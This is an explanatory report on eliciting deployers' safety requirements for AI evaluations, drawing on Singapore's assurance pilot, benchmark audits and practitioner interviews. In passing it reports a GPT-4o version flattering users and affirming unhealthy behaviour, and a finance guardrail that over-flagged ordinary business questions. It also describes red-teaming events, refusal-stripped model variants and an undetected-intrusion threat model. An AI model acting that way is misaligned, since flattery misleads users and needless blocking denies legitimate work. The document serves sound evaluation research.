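# Finding out what safety AI deployers need before building evaluations

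## Deployers, safety requirements and how evaluators choose what to test

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves in ways that could hurt someone. The evaluator gives the system a set of inputs, compares the outputs with a standard and reports the result. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on research priorities from Singapore's AI safety institute, notes that regulations and company commitments already require risk assessment, and that the resulting decisions determine whether systems costing billions of dollars can be used.

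Before building an evaluation, somebody has to decide which situations to test. Researchers commonly do this by imagining what could go wrong. Organisations that deploy models may know things about their own setting that no researcher would think of, and software engineers have spent decades developing methods for gathering this kind of knowledge.

### The people around one hospital tool

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, created an application that reads doctors' reports on colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) and the laboratory's reports on any tissue removed. The application extracts the main facts, such as the number and size of polyps (growths that can turn into cancer), and recommends when the patient should come back, following guidelines from a US task force of medical societies. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025),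 a case study from a Singapore body that promotes AI testing, describes the application and how an outside firm tested it.

Anthropic is the developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model, because the tool runs on a fine-tuned version of its Claude model, one given extra training for a purpose. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the model in its own work. SoftServe, a consulting company, was the evaluator, although the hospital's staff had already done some evaluation themselves. The clinicians are the users. The patients are affected persons because the tool's output affects them even though they don't use it. All of these people and organisations are stakeholders, since each can affect the system or be affected by it.

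One organisation can hold several of these roles. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the EU AI Act's official text, defines a deployer as anyone "using an AI system under its authority" outside personal, non-professional activity. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A European hospital that built an AI system for its own wards would probably be both.

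The roles matter because the people who test a model and the people who use it often have little contact. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Safety*, observe that developers' internal evaluations tend to leave deployers out. They also distinguish evaluating a model from evaluating the whole system around it. A model that recognises objects well does not make a self-parking car safe, because the car must also steer and brake. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) makes the same point about language models, which users reach through systems that include search functions, filters and other tools. The amount of error that is tolerable also depends on the setting. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives the example of a clinic, where less error is tolerable than in a customer service chatbot.

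### From a harm to a test case

Five terms that people easily run together mark different stages between something bad happening to a patient and an evaluator's spreadsheet.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the hospital tool |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or loss to someone | A patient's cancer grows unnoticed because the next colonoscopy came years too late |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The summary gives one polyp where the report describes four |
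| Safety requirement | A checkable statement of what the system must or must not do, so that a given harm does not happen | The number of polyps in the summary must equal the number in the report |
| Company policy | A rule that an organisation sets for its own conduct | Recommendations follow the task force's guidelines and add no unsupported medical advice |
| Test case | An input, a procedure and an expected outcome | One anonymised old report, the facts that specialists found in it, and a script that compares the tool's facts with theirs |

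A hazard doesn't always lead to harm. A clinician may notice the wrong count, or the error may not change the recommendation. Looking for hazards is still useful because an analyst can do it before anyone gets hurt. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes the usual procedure for health software, which is to ask "what if" each function of the product went wrong.

The difference between a policy and a requirement causes more trouble in practice. A policy can serve several purposes. The hospital wanted strict adherence to the guidelines both to protect patients and to avoid legal claims. An evaluator also can't always check a policy as written. "No unsupported medical advice", for example, becomes a requirement only after someone decides what counts as support.

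Each test case covers a single situation, but the requirement applies to every report the tool will ever read. SoftServe and the hospital had about 100 reports and concluded that real reports vary more than a sample of that size can show.

### How evaluators choose scenarios now

According to AI Verify Foundation's main report on the Singapore tests, anyone testing an application has to choose which risks to test for, which measures and input data to use, and who or what will judge the outputs. The choice of risks comes first and limits the others. Evaluators can choose risks in several ways, and most combine more than one.

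Many evaluators start from a risk taxonomy, an existing list of the kinds of thing that go wrong, and write test inputs under each heading. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* names four common risks for applications that use language models: hallucination (false statements presented as fact), undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to prompts written to make the model misbehave. The list is part of IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from a Singapore government agency. The guidelines drew on testing by over 30 companies and comments from more than 60. A list like this keeps evaluators from forgetting a whole category, but it is much less help in deciding what to test within one. For example, a wrong polyp count and a wrong adjective both fall under hallucination, and an evaluator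 can't tell from the heading which error could be fatal.

Security specialists prefer threat models, which describe who might use an AI system to do damage and how. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) set out a sequence that begins with the decision the evaluation must inform. The evaluator then works through threat models, risk scenarios (threat models with concrete targets and time-frames), the capabilities an attacker would most need, and the level at which each capability becomes dangerous. In their worked example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official is worried only about insiders, who already know the target, so the evaluator can leave out scouting from outside. The remaining capability is moving from one machine to another inside the network, and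 a possible threshold is doing so without being detected by standard security software.

This method already involves some elicitation, because the official's answers shape the test. But those answers come from one decision-maker, and the procedure applies only when there is an attacker, whereas the colonoscopy tool miscounts polyps without being attacked.

Evaluators can also draw test scenarios from regulation. The EU AI Act's list of serious incidents includes death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. An evaluator can work backwards from each of these to situations that might cause it. The Act bases a system's "intended purpose" on the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so an evaluator who starts there is relying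 on the supplier's account, which may differ from how the system is used on a hospital ward, for example. The definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" somewhat broadens the range of uses to consider, but someone still has to work out which misuses to expect.

Evaluators can also reuse earlier benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs with a scoring rule. Reusing one takes little work and lets evaluators compare systems, but it also brings in its makers' choices about what to ask, along with shortcomings that auditors have measured. Changi General Hospital took a similar shortcut before SoftServe arrived by scoring its summaries with a popular open-source metric.

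Evaluators' remaining option is to think of ways a system could fail, or to hire people to provoke failures. This can uncover failures that no list contains, but it is limited by what those people know. In April 2025, according to Singapore AISI, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed that a version of GPT-4o flattered users excessively, even affirming some users' unhealthy behaviour.

### Requirements engineering, and two meanings of "elicit"

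Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering concerned with what a system must do. Engineers find out the requirements, write them down, settle conflicts over them and check that the written version is right. Finding them out is called elicitation. In their survey of the field, *Requirements Elicitation*, Zowghi and Coulin describe it as "seeking, uncovering, acquiring, and elaborating requirements". They stress that engineers do more than collect existing requirements, since some emerge only during the work.

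Zowghi and Coulin divide the work of eliciting requirements into five activities. For the hospital tool, an interviewer would study how the endoscopy unit runs, including its politics; list possible sources, such as staff, guidelines, old reports and existing software; identify who has a stake; choose techniques; and then start asking. The interviewer would repeat these steps in growing detail, but the work often ends because time or money runs out before the requirements are complete. Zowghi and Coulin also cite research on why analysts choose a particular technique. Possible reasons include that the analyst knows no other or has a favourite.

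AI testers also use "elicit" to mean getting a model to show what it can do, for instance by giving it tools or by testing a version without the safeguards that make it refuse. Singapore AISI uses the word this way when it says that evaluators must elicit dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, to assess certain hazards. Such testing cannot establish what a hospital needs the model to do or not do. Below, "elicitation" without a qualifier means finding out requirements from people, documents and practice.

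### Where a need can get lost

Between a need that someone has and a test that checks it there are four points at which the need can disappear.

**Stakeholder omission** occurs when nobody asks the person who knows about a need. Zowghi and Coulin remark that a project's sponsor is usually its most visible stakeholder, though the actual users may matter more. Suppose the hospital's clerks book follow-up examinations from the summaries. A clerk would know that a recommendation of "three to five years" leaves open which year to book. An interviewer who talks only to gastroenterologists won't record the clerks' need for a specific year.

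A **tacit requirement** is a need that someone acts on every day but doesn't mention when asked, because it seems too obvious or is hard to put into words. For example, endoscopists write in abbreviations, and one of them might never think to mention that an AI tool must understand phrases like "8mm sessile NICE 2 rectal polyp". Zowghi and Coulin note that a concept that is perfectly clear in one community can be opaque in another, and that often neither side notices.

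Elicitation bias is systematic distortion caused by the question, the interviewer or the setting. An interviewer who opens by reading out four standard risks, for example, may well hear examples of those same four. Every format has some weakness of this kind. Structured interviews tend to close off new ideas, unstructured ones can dwell on one subject and skip another, and questionnaires give respondents no chance to clear up a misunderstanding. A biased answer is in one respect worse than no answer, because it makes the record look complete.

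An evaluator can record a deployer's requirement correctly and still choose the wrong test for it. A hospital may say that summaries must be accurate, and the evaluator may then use a standard summary-quality score. AI Verify Foundation warns that such a score can give every claim in the source equal weight, although a wrong polyp count may make the whole summary worthless. The hospital's tool extracts eight facts, so with equal weights a summary that gets only the polyp count wrong scores 87.5 percent. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification meets the need. This summary could pass verification against a threshold of 85 percent, but the threshold would fail validation because it allows a wrong polyp count.

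A need can be lost at any of the four points, so moderate losses add up quickly. If 80 percent of the needs that reached each point got through, only about 41 percent (0.8⁴) would end in a correct test. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why fixing one point may help less than expected. Interviewing twice as many doctors doesn't uncover what clerks need, and it uncovers little of what all doctors take for granted. Some losses are also harder to spot afterwards than others. An evaluator can see that a test measures the wrong thing by comparing it with the interview notes, but if an interview never took place, there are no notes to check.

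### What "representative" and "non-obvious" mean

A set of requirements is representative if it reflects the needs of a stated population, both in what it includes and in how much weight it gives each need. The population has to be stated first because a set that represents Singapore's public hospitals may misrepresent private clinics, or the patients of either. Singapore AISI has a narrower standard, which is that test data should be representative of a system's purpose. For example, a medical documentation system should be tested on clinician-patient summaries, not multiple-choice questions. Data can meet that standard even if the requirements behind it come from a single department. Coverage, by contrast, is the share of all relevant requirements that an elicitation has found, so a small random sample of needs can be representative but have very low coverage.

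A requirement is non-obvious if the evaluator would not have written it down without elicitation. The fair baseline is what the evaluator could list from existing taxonomies, threat models, laws and benchmarks, plus a serious attempt at brainstorming. One way to measure non-obviousness is to have evaluators write their list before the interviews and then count the requirements that the interviews add. Some of these may be unimportant, since interviews can also add trivia. Others may be obvious to the people who do the work. For example, endoscopists know the abbreviations in colonoscopy reports so well that they may never mention them to an outsider.

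A method can find needs that are representative of deployers or needs that are new to evaluators without doing both. A questionnaire sent to a random sample of several hundred hospitals can show accurately how many of them worry about each item, but if the items came from the evaluator's own list, it won't reveal any new needs. A researcher who spends a month in one endoscopy unit may find a dozen needs that no evaluator had thought of, without learning whether any other hospital shares them.

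Rare needs make the conflict worse. If one deployer in a hundred has a certain need, a random sample of 20 deployers has about an 18 percent chance of including at least one of them. With 300 deployers, the chance rises to 95 percent. But if only one in five deployers with the need would mention it when asked, the chance of hearing about it from those 300 is about 45 percent. An evaluator looking for rare needs does better to seek out unusual deployers, which makes the sample unrepresentative. After identifying a need through close observation, the evaluator can survey a representative sample to estimate how many other deployers have it.

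## Audits and interviews on the gap between safety benchmarks and deployment

Evaluators need to interview deployers only if existing benchmarks don't already test what deployers need. The most direct way to check this would be to list the needs of a group of deployers and count how many of those needs existing benchmarks cover. The evidence so far is less direct. Some researchers have audited the benchmarks, and others have asked people who build and use AI systems whether benchmarks help them.

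### An audit of 210 safety benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, looked for common weaknesses in 210 safety benchmarks. They searched a preprint library and the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for papers with "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy" in the title or abstract. They coded benchmarks in batches until new ones stopped revealing new patterns, at about 160, then added 50 more to make sure. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the result.

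This procedure is good for finding the different kinds of weakness. But the sample wasn't random, so the percentages may not hold for safety benchmarks in general, and Yu and colleagues themselves advise reading their counts as indicative. Several are lopsided enough that modest errors wouldn't change the picture:

- 170 benchmarks (81 percent) test for harms that researchers already understand, with triggers prepared in advance. Only two explore harms that nobody had anticipated.
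- 166 (79 percent) rely mainly or wholly on the share of responses that pass or fail.
- 143 (68 percent) use isolated exchanges of one prompt and one response.
- 79 (38 percent) ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.
- 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines.

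How much these weaknesses matter depends on the deployer. For Changi General Hospital, a pass rate that ignores severity would have the same flaw as a summary score that weights all facts equally. Testing single exchanges suits the hospital's tool quite well, because the tool reads a patient's reports and returns a summary, but it is a much bigger limitation for a company whose chatbot talks to the same users for months. A harm that researchers already understand may also be the one a deployer is worried about. The audit shows that most safety benchmarks are narrow, so they probably miss things, but Yu and colleagues had no list of deployers' needs to compare them with.

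Even a sound test can mislead a deployer who doesn't know how often each situation comes up. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2024, refused about 83 percent of requests for sexual content and 85 percent of requests involving violence or extremism. The two figures suggest roughly equal protection. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of requests that the model did not refuse by how often such requests occur in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations:

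- Sexual content: (1 − 0.826) × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0103
- Violence or extremism: (1 − 0.847) × 0.0079 ≈ 0.0012

By this estimate, sexual content gets through more than eight times as often. But the frequencies come from WildChat's users, and a bank's employees presumably ask for different things. To interpret the two refusal rates, each deployer would need to know how often its own users make each kind of request, perhaps from its own logs.

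### Five benchmarks drawn from the same kind of policy

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests whether deployers can rely on a score labelled "privacy" to measure privacy. It covers five popular benchmarks, all of which take their harm categories from AI providers' usage policies, so if any benchmarks agree with one another, these should. Each consists of a set of prompts and a scorer, which is a judge model with instructions for deciding whether a response is unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell gave every set of prompts to 13 small open models and had every scorer grade all the responses, which made 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer.

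The scorer from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark rated 97 percent of the responses to that benchmark's prompts unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer rated only about 12 percent of the same responses unsafe. The first scorer counts almost any answer as a failure, while the second requires specific harmful details. Across the experiment, changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the prompts did for 8 of the 13 models, a finding Khan and Hadfield-Menell call suggestive.

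They also looked at individual categories of harm. If "privacy" means the same thing in every benchmark, two benchmarks should rank the models similarly on privacy. Those two rankings should also be more similar to each other than either is to its own benchmark's rankings for other harms, such as malware. The table gives the average rank correlation for each comparison, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

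| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
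| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four categories pass and three fail by such small margins that a different set of 13 models might have reversed the results. The last three fail by more than 0.3, which is harder to attribute to chance. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat the analysis as exploratory because they matched the categories by their labels, and two benchmarks may have meant different things by "privacy". However, someone choosing a model for a hospital or a bank faces the same problem when benchmarks use one label for different things.

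Among the prompts on which scorers disagreed most, one type asks how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, and others penalise only step-by-step help. A security company that trains its staff to prevent such spying would want the explanation, whereas a children's homework app probably wouldn't. Without knowing the setting, a scorer has no good way to choose between the two standards.

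The rankings were also least stable for the kind of model a specialised deployer is likely to consider. One model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions depending on the combination of prompts and scorer, while the safest and least safe models kept their places fairly well. All the models were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Financial risks that general filters miss

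Unlike the two audits, *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from what a particular industry needs. The team, mostly from the financial information company Bloomberg, wrote a risk taxonomy for investment firms, brokers and the technology companies that serve them. Its 14 categories include familiar ones, such as offensive language and personal data, and others that come from the industry's rules. For example, "financial services impartiality" covers advice on what to buy or sell and suggestions of whom to trade with, and "financial services misconduct" covers inside information, market manipulation and bribery.

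General taxonomies can be both too lenient and too strict for financial firms. One general benchmark accepts financial advice if the model adds a disclaimer, which may not satisfy the rules brokers must follow. A question about whether a company has used child labour could violate many general taxonomies, although an analyst researching that company may have good reason to ask it.

Gehrmann and colleagues then tested four guardrails, filters that flag unsafe model inputs or outputs. They drew the test data from four events where security specialists, AI engineers and finance experts tried to make question-answering systems misbehave. The data contained 10,400 inputs, 5,898 of them unsafe, and 7,340 outputs, 772 of them unsafe. At least three trained annotators labelled most of it. With standard settings, the guardrails caught between 7 and 22 percent of the unsafe inputs and between 1 and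 12 percent of the unsafe outputs. Almost all the guardrails failed to flag "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a popular investment fund.

Adding the missing categories to the guardrails' instructions didn't solve the problem. The best detection rate on inputs rose to 35 percent, but that guardrail then also flagged about a third of 649 ordinary business questions, which would make it useless to an investment firm.

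Some of this failure is unsurprising, because the guardrails faced categories their makers never had in mind. But with standard settings, they also caught only 23 to 46 percent of unsafe inputs in the category closest to their original purpose, which covers violence, weapons, self-harm and the like. This is still indirect evidence about benchmarks, since it comes from guardrails. However, one of the guardrails used the same taxonomy as a major benchmark, and a test built on that taxonomy would presumably have the same gaps.

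The taxonomy also shows how much an evaluator can learn about an industry from laws, regulatory guidance and earlier research, the sources Gehrmann and colleagues relied on, without interviewing anyone. This works well in finance, where regulators have already written down many of the things that can go wrong, but it would work less well for requirements that no rule mentions. The data also contain just ten discriminatory inputs, because the testers were reluctant to type such prompts and the events didn't target them.

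### What practitioners say about benchmarks

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 about AI benchmarks of every kind. Eight worked in research, eight in product development or related jobs, and three in policy. The interviewers approached people they knew to have relevant expertise, asked them to recommend others, and posted invitations on LinkedIn and X.

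All 19 participants used benchmarks to compare models, but in product and policy work most found them inadequate for important decisions. A bad score could rule out a model, but a good score wasn't enough to launch it. One software developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. Another participant, who built safety tests for a company, couldn't use public ones because the company defined safety by its own policy. A doctoral student working on medical AI had found that multiple-choice questions poorly predicted how a model performs in a clinic.

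Participants usually responded by writing their own tests or having people check the outputs. Several thought experts had to be involved. A policy researcher said it is very hard to build an evaluation of a task you can't do yourself. The researcher had set up a system that let experts change the grading criteria and see how the scores changed.

Developers of safety benchmarks have similar doubts. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them between November 2025 and January 2026, recruiting through professional networks and social media. Four worked in industry at the time. They evaluated deployed systems through attempts to provoke failures, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. One described these internal tests as an ecosystem that constantly adapts. By contrast, only one of the five regularly updated a published benchmark.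 Another had planned to update theirs but gave up because nobody could tell whether anyone was using the benchmark.

This last detail suggests why the gap persists. A benchmark developer who never hears from deployers doesn't learn what the benchmark gets wrong and has little incentive to fix it. Deployers then have less reason to use it, which makes feedback even less likely.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) conducted a larger study, *Measuring Agents in Production*. It covers AI agents, systems in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams, starting with contacts at large technology companies and expanding from there. They also ran an online survey, advertised at a Berkeley conference, at an industry meetup, in an online course and on social media. Of the 306 respondents, 86 described a system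 already in use or in a pilot, and the main results concern those 86.

Among the deployed agents, 74 percent depended mainly on human evaluation. Pan and colleagues also report that 75 percent of teams used expert feedback or compared versions on live users instead of using formal benchmarks. They attribute this to a shortage of suitable benchmarks and the difficulty of making new ones. Some teams may never have looked for a benchmark, or may have wanted one and lacked the time to build it, so the figure doesn't show that three quarters of teams tried the available safety benchmarks and found them irrelevant.

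The interviews and survey also suggest what these deployers would want tested. About two thirds of the agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened, because teams preferred control to greater capability. Those teams would have learned little about their own products in 2025 from a test of how an agent behaves over hundreds of unsupervised steps. Some teams also kept old models running because a newer one could break an agent they had built around the old one's behavior. For these teams, an important test is whether everything that worked before the developer's upgrade still works after it, which the new model's higher place in a general ranking doesn't show.

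### How far these reports can be trusted

The three studies reach similar conclusions, but they are less independent than they look. In each, researchers at American universities recruited participants partly through their own professional networks. People who know such researchers and agree to talk to them about evaluation may well think about testing more than most deployers do. Pan and colleagues also studied only agents that had reached at least the pilot stage, so their sample leaves out teams whose agents failed earlier.

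The samples are also small, especially in Li and colleagues' study. Suppose that all four of their industry participants avoided published benchmarks for deployed systems, and that the four were a random sample of people in such jobs. If only 47 percent of people in those jobs avoided them, a random sample of four would still all do so about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Four people can therefore agree even when a practice is far from universal. Li and colleagues present their work as an early snapshot, and it supports little more than that. The 86 systems in the agent survey support firmer estimates, but respondents could skip questions, so some percentages are based on fewer answers. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

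Interview participants may want to appear competent, as both Hardy and colleagues and Li and colleagues note, and a larger sample wouldn't correct for that. An engineer is unlikely to tell an interviewer that the company chose a model because it topped a leaderboard, even if it did. The researchers in these studies didn't check the answers against company records. The interviews also can't show whether companies' internal tests work better than benchmarks. Outsiders rarely see those tests, and a team can sincerely believe that its staff's impressions are more reliable than a benchmark without having compared the two.

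The reports show that many practitioners find public benchmarks insufficient. They reveal much less about which requirements the benchmarks miss, because the interviewers mostly asked about benchmarks and not about harms. The Singapore pilot, which paired deployers with testers, comes closer to identifying those requirements.

Government consultations could reach organisations outside the researchers' circles. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced virtual workshops for healthcare, financial services and education (NIST, *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption*). In March 2026 the American National Standards Institute passed on the invitation and encouraged people with concrete examples of success or failure to apply by 20 March (ANSI, 2026). According to the trade publication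 MeriTalk, CAISI particularly wanted to know how organisations procure, evaluate and integrate AI systems. Stevie Bergman, CAISI's head of applied systems, told the trade publication GovCIO Media that deployers need a way to work out which system is best for their own uses.

CAISI is asking the right kinds of organisation, but its question is about adoption. Someone explaining what hinders adoption in a school district may talk about budgets, contracts and training without mentioning how a tutoring system could hurt a pupil. The participants also volunteered, so the sessions are better for collecting examples than for estimating how common a problem is. To get safety requirements from the same people, an evaluator would have to ask them separately what has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong, and for whom.

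### The case for scenarios that researchers imagine

Deployers can only report what they see, and they wouldn't see some of the worst harms. A bank that uses a language model to summarise contracts doesn't know whether the same model could help someone attack a power station. Its staff would have no reason to mention this in an interview, and no particular expertise in it. Gekker and colleagues designed their procedure for this setting. They recommend concentrating on capabilities that remove a bottleneck for attackers, handle the hardest part of an attack, or let attackers work on a much larger scale. Judging these capabilities takes expertise in attacks that most deployers lack.

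Interviews can also miss rare failures. Even 300 interviews about the past year would very probably miss a failure that affects one deployer in 10,000 each year, and no interviewee can have witnessed a harm that has never happened. Waiting until deployers have experienced a failure is reasonable for minor errors, but less so when the first case could be a disaster.

Other harms are spread so widely that each deployer sees only a small, harmless-looking part. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of many financial firms relying on one model with a slight bias towards certain investments. Each firm's advice might look sensible even as their combined effect destabilises the market. Their taxonomy leaves this risk out because it covers only risks visible in a message's content. A reviewer checking one firm's outputs would miss it for the same reason.

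Researchers can sometimes estimate such effects by combining sources that no deployer has. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts that resulted in injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both responded inadequately 12.5 percent of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for the OpenAI model, largely because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate depends on assumptions about how often teenagers have such conversations, and it doesn't count actual injuries. Still, it shows that testing one system at a time can miss the scale of a problem.

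These considerations justify tests of whether a model gives attackers significant help, tests for severe failures too rare for deployers to have seen, and studies of what happens when many organisations depend on the same model. They don't justify using a general harm benchmark as evidence that a hospital tool or an investment assistant is safe, because the relevant mistakes happen during ordinary work and the staff know a great deal about them. Nor do they justify a list of harmful prompts just because the prompts are about crime. By Gekker and colleagues' standard, an evaluator should be able to explain who would cause the harm, what decision depends on the result and what level of capability would be dangerous. Their paper presents practitioners' views and no experiments, so it offers good reasons for the procedure but no evidence that tests designed this way predict harm better.

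Deployers also know some of the facts needed for a good threat model. In the example of an insider attacking critical infrastructure, the danger threshold depended on what standard security software would detect. The people who run such networks know which software is installed and which of its warnings staff ignore. An evaluator who starts from an imagined attack can still interview them about these details.

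### Comparison and fixed tests

Researchers' benchmarks also let people compare models on a fixed test. Hardy and colleagues found that participants in research, product development and policy all valued this. One developer interviewed by Li and colleagues said that safety benchmarks could be used to hold companies to account, independently of their own model development. Outsiders can't see a deployer's private tests or repeat them on another model, so those tests can't easily serve either purpose.

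Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, show what a fair comparison requires, using the example of a Norwegian public agency choosing between language models. A collection of 24 Norwegian test datasets contained nothing on safety, so the agency would have had no suitable benchmark. Gautam and colleagues wrote eight scenarios and had one AI model play the user while another graded the conversation. With a strong model in both roles, the scores almost perfectly distinguished ordinary models from versions with their refusals removed. However, a single run could be misleading. For the ordinary models, its score typically differed from the average of ten runs by about 8 points out of 100. After nine runs, the difference was under 1 point.

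Scores are comparable only while the scenarios, the grading rules and the models that play the user and the judge stay the same. Even then, a higher score doesn't prove greater safety in Norwegian public services. Gautam and colleagues leave that judgment to the team deploying the model and to experts in the field. When they compared two real candidates, Borealis and Gemma 3, which was safer depended on the type of scenario and on how they measured risk. An agency would therefore need to know which scenarios matter most to the people it serves before it could use the result.

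Fixed tests also become less valid over time. One benchmark developer told Li and colleagues that a prompt is valid only until someone shares it, because model developers' training data will soon include it. The benchmark developer therefore gave each published dataset an estimated expiry date. Keeping the prompts secret slows this process but makes it harder for outsiders to check them.

Evaluators can compare models using scenarios from any source, not just researchers' imaginations, as long as every model gets the same ones. For example, they could interview the Norwegian agency's caseworkers and the people who rely on its advice, turn what they said into scenarios, and run them on every candidate model.

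## What deployers asked for when paired with testers in Singapore

From February to May 2025, AI Verify Foundation and its parent agency, IMDA, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which brought together 17 organisations with generative AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included Changi General Hospital's colonoscopy tool, an airport's chatbot, a bank's email-drafting tool, a system for screening job candidates and a scam checker run by volunteers. Each organisation began by naming the risks that mattered most to it.

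The participants came from ten industries and nine jurisdictions, according to AI Verify Foundation's main report. Twelve of the applications were for an organisation's own staff, and five were for customers or the public. Sixteen were live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users.

The main report calls all 17 organisations deployers, but five of them built their applications for clients to use and so know those clients' needs only second-hand. One of the five, Fourtitude, makes a customer service chatbot for utilities, government agencies and similar clients.

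### The risks that deployers named

The table shows how many applications the testers examined for each risk, and how many deployers gave a risk high priority but left it untested during the pilot.

| Risk | Tested | High priority but not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate, incomplete or unreliable output | 15 | 2 |
| Breach of rules specific to the use | 9 | 2 |
| Unsafe content | 9 | 1 |
| Damage to reputation | 5 | 3 |
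| Unfair bias | 5 | 2 |
| Security | 3 | 3 |
| Inappropriate disclosure of data | 3 | 1 |
| Too little transparency for users | 1 | 1 |

The last column is less certain than the one before it because it depends on matching two sets of numbers in a chart by their order. The match is probably right, since the combined totals fall steadily from 17 to 2, as they would in a sorted chart, and Fourtitude gave accuracy high priority without testing it. If so, all 17 deployers considered accuracy a high priority. Even if the match is wrong, the deployers had 65 priorities in total, and the testers covered 50 of them.

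Accuracy was deployers' top concern, which sets the pilot apart from the safety benchmarks in the previous section. None of the ten harm categories that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared is about getting facts right. But the pilot's categories are very broad. "Inaccurate output" includes both a wrong polyp count and a clumsy translation, so the figures show what kinds of failure worried deployers but not what an evaluator should put in a test.

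### Few benchmarks and little test data

Testers used an off-the-shelf benchmark for only five of the 17 applications. They simulated ordinary and unusual use for ten, used data specific to the application for nine, and tried to provoke failures in seven. The main report's chart labels the bar for benchmarks "Classification or Recommendation", apparently by mistake, since the other bars cover the three other sources of test data that the report describes.

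Deployers and their testers used benchmarks for risks that many applications share, such as toxic content. They didn't use them to check whether an application's answers agreed with the deployer's own documents, since no public benchmark contains those documents. Benchmarks had limits even for shared risks. AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025) describes how the testing firm AIDX ran about 500 benchmark cases and 700 synthetic adversarial ones on a health information chatbot from Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency. AIDX and Synapxe concluded that fixed test sets didn't capture how people use such an application, and that the adversarial prompts were often unlike anything a real user would type.

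Thirteen of the 17 pairs reported difficulty finding or generating relevant test data, while five reported problems with technical access and five with confidentiality constraints. Data from live use weren't available during the pilot. At Standard Chartered, an international bank, the test data for the email-drafting tool began with 20 invented customers and two draft emails for each. The bank and its tester, PwC, then made up more customers, including unusual ones, but making them realistic took expertise in wealth management. The bank spent about 100 hours on the whole exercise and PwC about 520.

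Most pairs spent 50 to 100 hours. They used so much of the pilot to decide what to test and how that they had little time left to run tests, and most ran only a few hundred cases. A deployer can therefore state a need clearly and still get little or no testing of it.

### Starting from a framework

Deployers and testers listed risks in two ways, which AI Verify Foundation calls structured down-selection and the bottom-up approach. In down-selection, a pair takes a comprehensive risk framework and rates each item's importance to the application. In the bottom-up approach, the pair starts with what matters to the deployer and the people affected, and sets regulatory frameworks aside at first.

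AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) describes how Standard Chartered and its testing partner narrowed down what to test. They matched nine risk areas defined by the pilot's organisers to the bank's own risk categories and chose two: breaches of internal policy, and loss of trust or reputation. From these they derived six qualities to test, including accuracy, completeness and whether an email would hold a client's attention.

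For four of the six, PwC took the detailed requirements from the tool's system prompt, the standing instructions that the bank gives the model. One requirement concerned promissory words, which could lead a client to expect a guaranteed return. This was efficient because the bank had already written down what it wanted. But if the prompt's writers had forgotten a need, PwC's checklist would have omitted it too, and a tool that ignored that need could still get full marks.

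The company ultra mAInds sells UltraScale, a system that searches and translates an organisation's documents. In AI Verify Foundation's *UltraScale No-code AI-powered RAG Platform* (2025), the assurance firm AIQURIS rated UltraScale's risks under six headings: legal, security, ethics, performance, safety and sustainability. It judged the legal risks most serious, including unclear accountability and poor protection of confidential data. The partners then tested translation and harmful content. The pilot covered only technical tests, which can't establish who is accountable for a mistake, so it couldn't address some of the legal risks that AIQURIS had rated most serious.

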